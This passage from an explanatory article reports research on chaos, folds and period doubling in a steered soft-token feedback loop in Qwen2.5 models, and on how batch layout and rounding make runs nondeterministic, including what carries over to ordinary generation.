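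For a repeating loop in the full model, Jones multiplied the derivatives at all the states in the loop. The eigenvalues of the product are the loop's multipliers. If all of them are smaller than 1 in size, a small disturbance dies away and the loop is stable. Two kinds of border follow:

- At a fold, a multiplier reaches +1. The stable loop meets an unstable one and both vanish.
- At a period doubling, a multiplier reaches −1. A disturbance flips from side to side without shrinking, and a loop of twice the length typically takes over.

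Jones found the loops with Newton's method and solved for the steering strength at which a multiplier reached +1 or −1. Repeating this at slightly different temperatures traces the border as a curve through the plane, and the curve's position doesn't depend on the grid spacing. At a temperature of 0.77, the loop that produces "is it is it" ends in a fold at α = 0.062798. Ever thinner stripes with periods of 6, 8, 10 and so on lie beyond that border, and each stripe closer to the fold adds one more pair of tokens to the repeated text.

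In another loop, the model repeatedly writes a blank line followed by "The existence". The loop's period doubles from 3 to 6, then to 12, and keeps doubling until the loop becomes chaotic. Jones located nine doublings along one line of constant temperature. The distances between successive doublings shrank by a factor that approached a limit, and the last factor measured was 4.6688. Feigenbaum's constant, the limit for a large class of simple maps, is 4.6692. Mislabelled cells or rounding errors would be very unlikely to produce this agreement, so it is strong evidence that the period doubling is a real property of the loop.

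### Forecasting a slow passage

The theory of folds also predicts something a grid of colours doesn't show. Just beyond a fold the stable loop is gone, but the state still moves slowly when it comes near the loop's old position. Let u be the distance from that position along the critical direction, and ε the distance past the fold. After one trip round the old loop,

u' = u + aε + bu².

Jones calculated a and b from the model's derivatives, without fitting them to any runs. For the "is it" loop, a is −4.83 and b is −25.4. The state moves most slowly at u = 0, where a trip changes u by only aε. Crossing the slow stretch, which Jones defined as u between −0.1/|b| and 0.1/|b|, should take about

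(2/κ) arctan(0.1/κ) trips, where κ = √(abε).

This gives 70.4 trips for ε = 10⁻⁵, where the model took 71, and 13.2 trips for ε = 10⁻⁴, where it took 14.

Jones then located four new folds and recorded forecasts before running the test trajectories. Of 48 passage times, 42 were within one trip of this formula's forecast. All six misses were at one fold, where passages were 3.1% to 5.2% shorter than predicted.

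The total of 42 combines two rounds of testing. In the first, the formula was only the secondary forecast and was right 24 times out of 24. Jones made it the primary forecast for the second round, where it was right 18 times out of 24. Neither round fully met the success criterion set in advance, which required every primary forecast to be within one trip. Even so, a formula with no fitted numbers predicted passages of up to about 155 trips. This supports the calculated position and type of these folds, but it is little evidence about the map away from them.

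### How steering makes tokens compete

The derivative of the loop also helps to explain how steering produces chaos. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it is a product of three factors:

derivative = (1/T) × C × J.

J describes how the model's final activation responds to a change in the soft token. C is the covariance of the tokens' input vectors under the next-token probabilities, and is closely related to the Fisher information. If two tokens have probabilities p and 1 − p and their input vectors are a distance D apart, the variance along the line between them is p(1 − p)D². This is 0.25D² when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01D² when one has probability 0.99. A small change in the logits therefore moves the soft token much further when the tokens have similar probabilities.

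Steering could make small differences grow through the network factor J or through the output factor C/T. Jones first compared chaotic cells with almost unsteered ones at the same temperature. The output stage stretched small differences about 13 times as much per step in the chaotic cells, while the network stretched them by nearly the same amount in both groups.

The second comparison combined factors from the steered and unsteered models at the same recorded states, in 14 chaotic cells. Combining the steered output factor with the unsteered network factor raised the growth rate by 0.81 per step, while the opposite combination lowered it by 0.49. Jones also left the network unsteered and added a fixed bias to the logits. This produced chaos in 3.5% of cells, mostly at temperatures above 1.26, compared with 6.2% of cells under ordinary steering on a similar grid.

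These results are good evidence that, in the small model, steering acts mainly by making next tokens compete. The evidence is weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where using the steered output factor raised the growth rate by 0.23, but the interval includes zero. The network is still essential in the small model, because Jones proves that the loop could neither cycle nor become chaotic if the network passed its input straight through.

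The competition doesn't require a philosophical vector. On one grid, the philosophical vector made 6.8% of cells chaotic, while three random vectors of the same length made 7.6% to 12.5% chaotic. So the amount of chaos doesn't measure how well a vector represents a concept, although the choice of vector does affect which texts the stable loops produce.

### Outcomes hidden by a single starting state

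A map that starts every cell from the same state shows one outcome per cell, even where several are stable. At α = 0.0652 and a temperature of 0.70, the usual starting state leads to chaos, with text that switches irregularly between "The question" and "The existence". If the same model, with the same prompt and settings, starts from a state taken from the "is it" loop, it keeps writing "is it".

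To find such cells, Jones redrew the main region eight times on a 192 × 256 grid. One map used the usual start, three used other starts, and four swept across the grid, starting each cell from the final state of its neighbour. Two families of loops appeared. In one, the model writes "is" with various continuations, and in the other it writes a blank line followed by "The". Both families were present in 9,675 of the 49,152 cells, or 20%. Jones also proved that, at one setting, a loop from each family is stable. The proof used interval arithmetic, which keeps strict bounds on every rounding error.

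Some borders on the original map therefore mark a change in which outcome the starting state reaches, and both outcomes exist on either side. Jones examined eight places where the family changed. Two were borders of this kind, two marked the end of a family and four remained unresolved. (In the study of dynamical systems, the states that lead to one outcome form its basin of attraction. These basins are different from the compressed areas that Finlayson and colleagues call basins.)

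The chaotic area depended less on the starting state. On a wider plane, three random starting states gave the same result as the usual one for whether a cell was chaotic in about 99% of cells, but the same period in only 87% to 93%.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Across 19 prompts, 48.3% of the cells were chaotic for at least one prompt, but only 3.0% were chaotic for at least half. The detailed borders on the main map are therefore specific to one prompt.

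### Batch layout and reproducibility

Two runs of the same cell can differ even though the loop makes no random choices. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which leaves 0 instead of 0.1. When a processor handles several requests together, the size of the batch can change the order of addition inside the model.

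Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic cells twice for 1,500 steps in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. The two runs' text differed within the last 500 steps in 173 of the chaotic cells and 7 of the periodic ones. When Jones kept the layout the same, the runs matched exactly in every cell.

The Lyapunov exponent λ explains the contrast. At λ = 0.3, a relative difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 1% after ln(10¹⁴)/0.3 ≈ 107 steps, whereas in a stable loop the same difference shrinks.

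In a chaotic cell, the exponent is a better quantity to map than the exact text. Jones's separate implementation of the model gave exponents of 0.098 and 0.354 at two chaotic cells, close to the 0.113 and 0.359 on the map. The map also requires high precision, because in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, runs with different batch layouts diverged within one or two steps in almost every cell, including the periodic ones.

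### What carries over to ordinary generation

Jones does not claim that ordinary generation is chaotic in this sense. Ordinary generation adds every token to the context, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation. Repetition also works differently in ordinary generation. Farid found that each repetition in the context made GPT-2 and Pythia more likely to repeat the text again, up to a limit, whereas Jones's loop keeps no record of earlier repetitions.

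*Chaos in reason* (2026) compared ordinary reasoning runs that began almost identically. The difference between their activations shrank while the runs produced the same tokens and jumped when their tokens differed. The paper treats this as a sign of sensitivity to small changes, but the jumps prevented a reliable estimate of a single exponent for how fast the difference grows.

The less likely tokens in the mixture matter in Jones's soft loop. The "is it" loop depends on blending "it" with "there" and "is" with "'s", so it doesn't exist under greedy decoding at any steering strength tested from 0 to 0.12. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025), by contrast, reports that models given soft tokens rely mainly on the most probable one. If that were the case here, the soft loop might still resemble ordinary generation.

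A sharp border can also come from the feedback procedure instead of the model. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) repeatedly resampled tokens arranged in a ring and found a precise transition near a temperature of 0.44. Below that temperature, a newline token took over most of the ring. Adding one beginning-of-text token cut the share of the ring held by one token from 74% to 24%. Vera Zúñiga recommends varying the procedure while keeping the model fixed, then varying the model while keeping the procedure fixed.

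Jones's results allow part of that comparison. The share of temperatures with chaos rose from a third to more than four fifths when Qwen2.5-7B read its last 8 or 16 soft tokens instead of one. Chaos also appeared without steering in eleven of fourteen models tested on regular grids. The feedback procedure therefore strongly affects how common chaos is, but reading more tokens doesn't remove it.

Sampling removes some of the map's fine structure. Near one fold, the slow phases lasted 120 steps on average with the exact soft token and 7.8 steps when Jones replaced it with the average of eight sampled tokens. With a single sampled token, they became rare. An ordinary steering map therefore probably won't show the thin stripes beside the fold.

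Ordinary generation can be sensitive to batch layout even without chaos. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this sensitivity to rounding errors, which can change which token ranks first when the top probabilities are nearly equal. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), that study found that accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and batch configurations, even with greedy decoding.

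Jones tested Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems and found that changing the batch layout changed 21% of the Soft Thinking answers and 2.3% of those from ordinary greedy reasoning. Blending tokens explains little of this gap, because the layout still changed 17.6% of answers when the Soft Thinking procedure fed back only the most probable token. Soft Thinking also answered at most 30% of the problems correctly, compared with 89% for greedy reasoning.

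In three models trained for reasoning, changing the batch layout altered 14.5% to 28.9% of Soft Thinking answers and 10.2% to 21.5% of answers from ordinary sampled reasoning. Nearly all the changes involved replies that had reached a length limit. Among problems where both runs finished within the limit, the layout changed 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers and none of 477 sampled ones. An experimenter making a steering map from final answers should therefore keep the batch layout the same in every cell and record how many replies were cut off.
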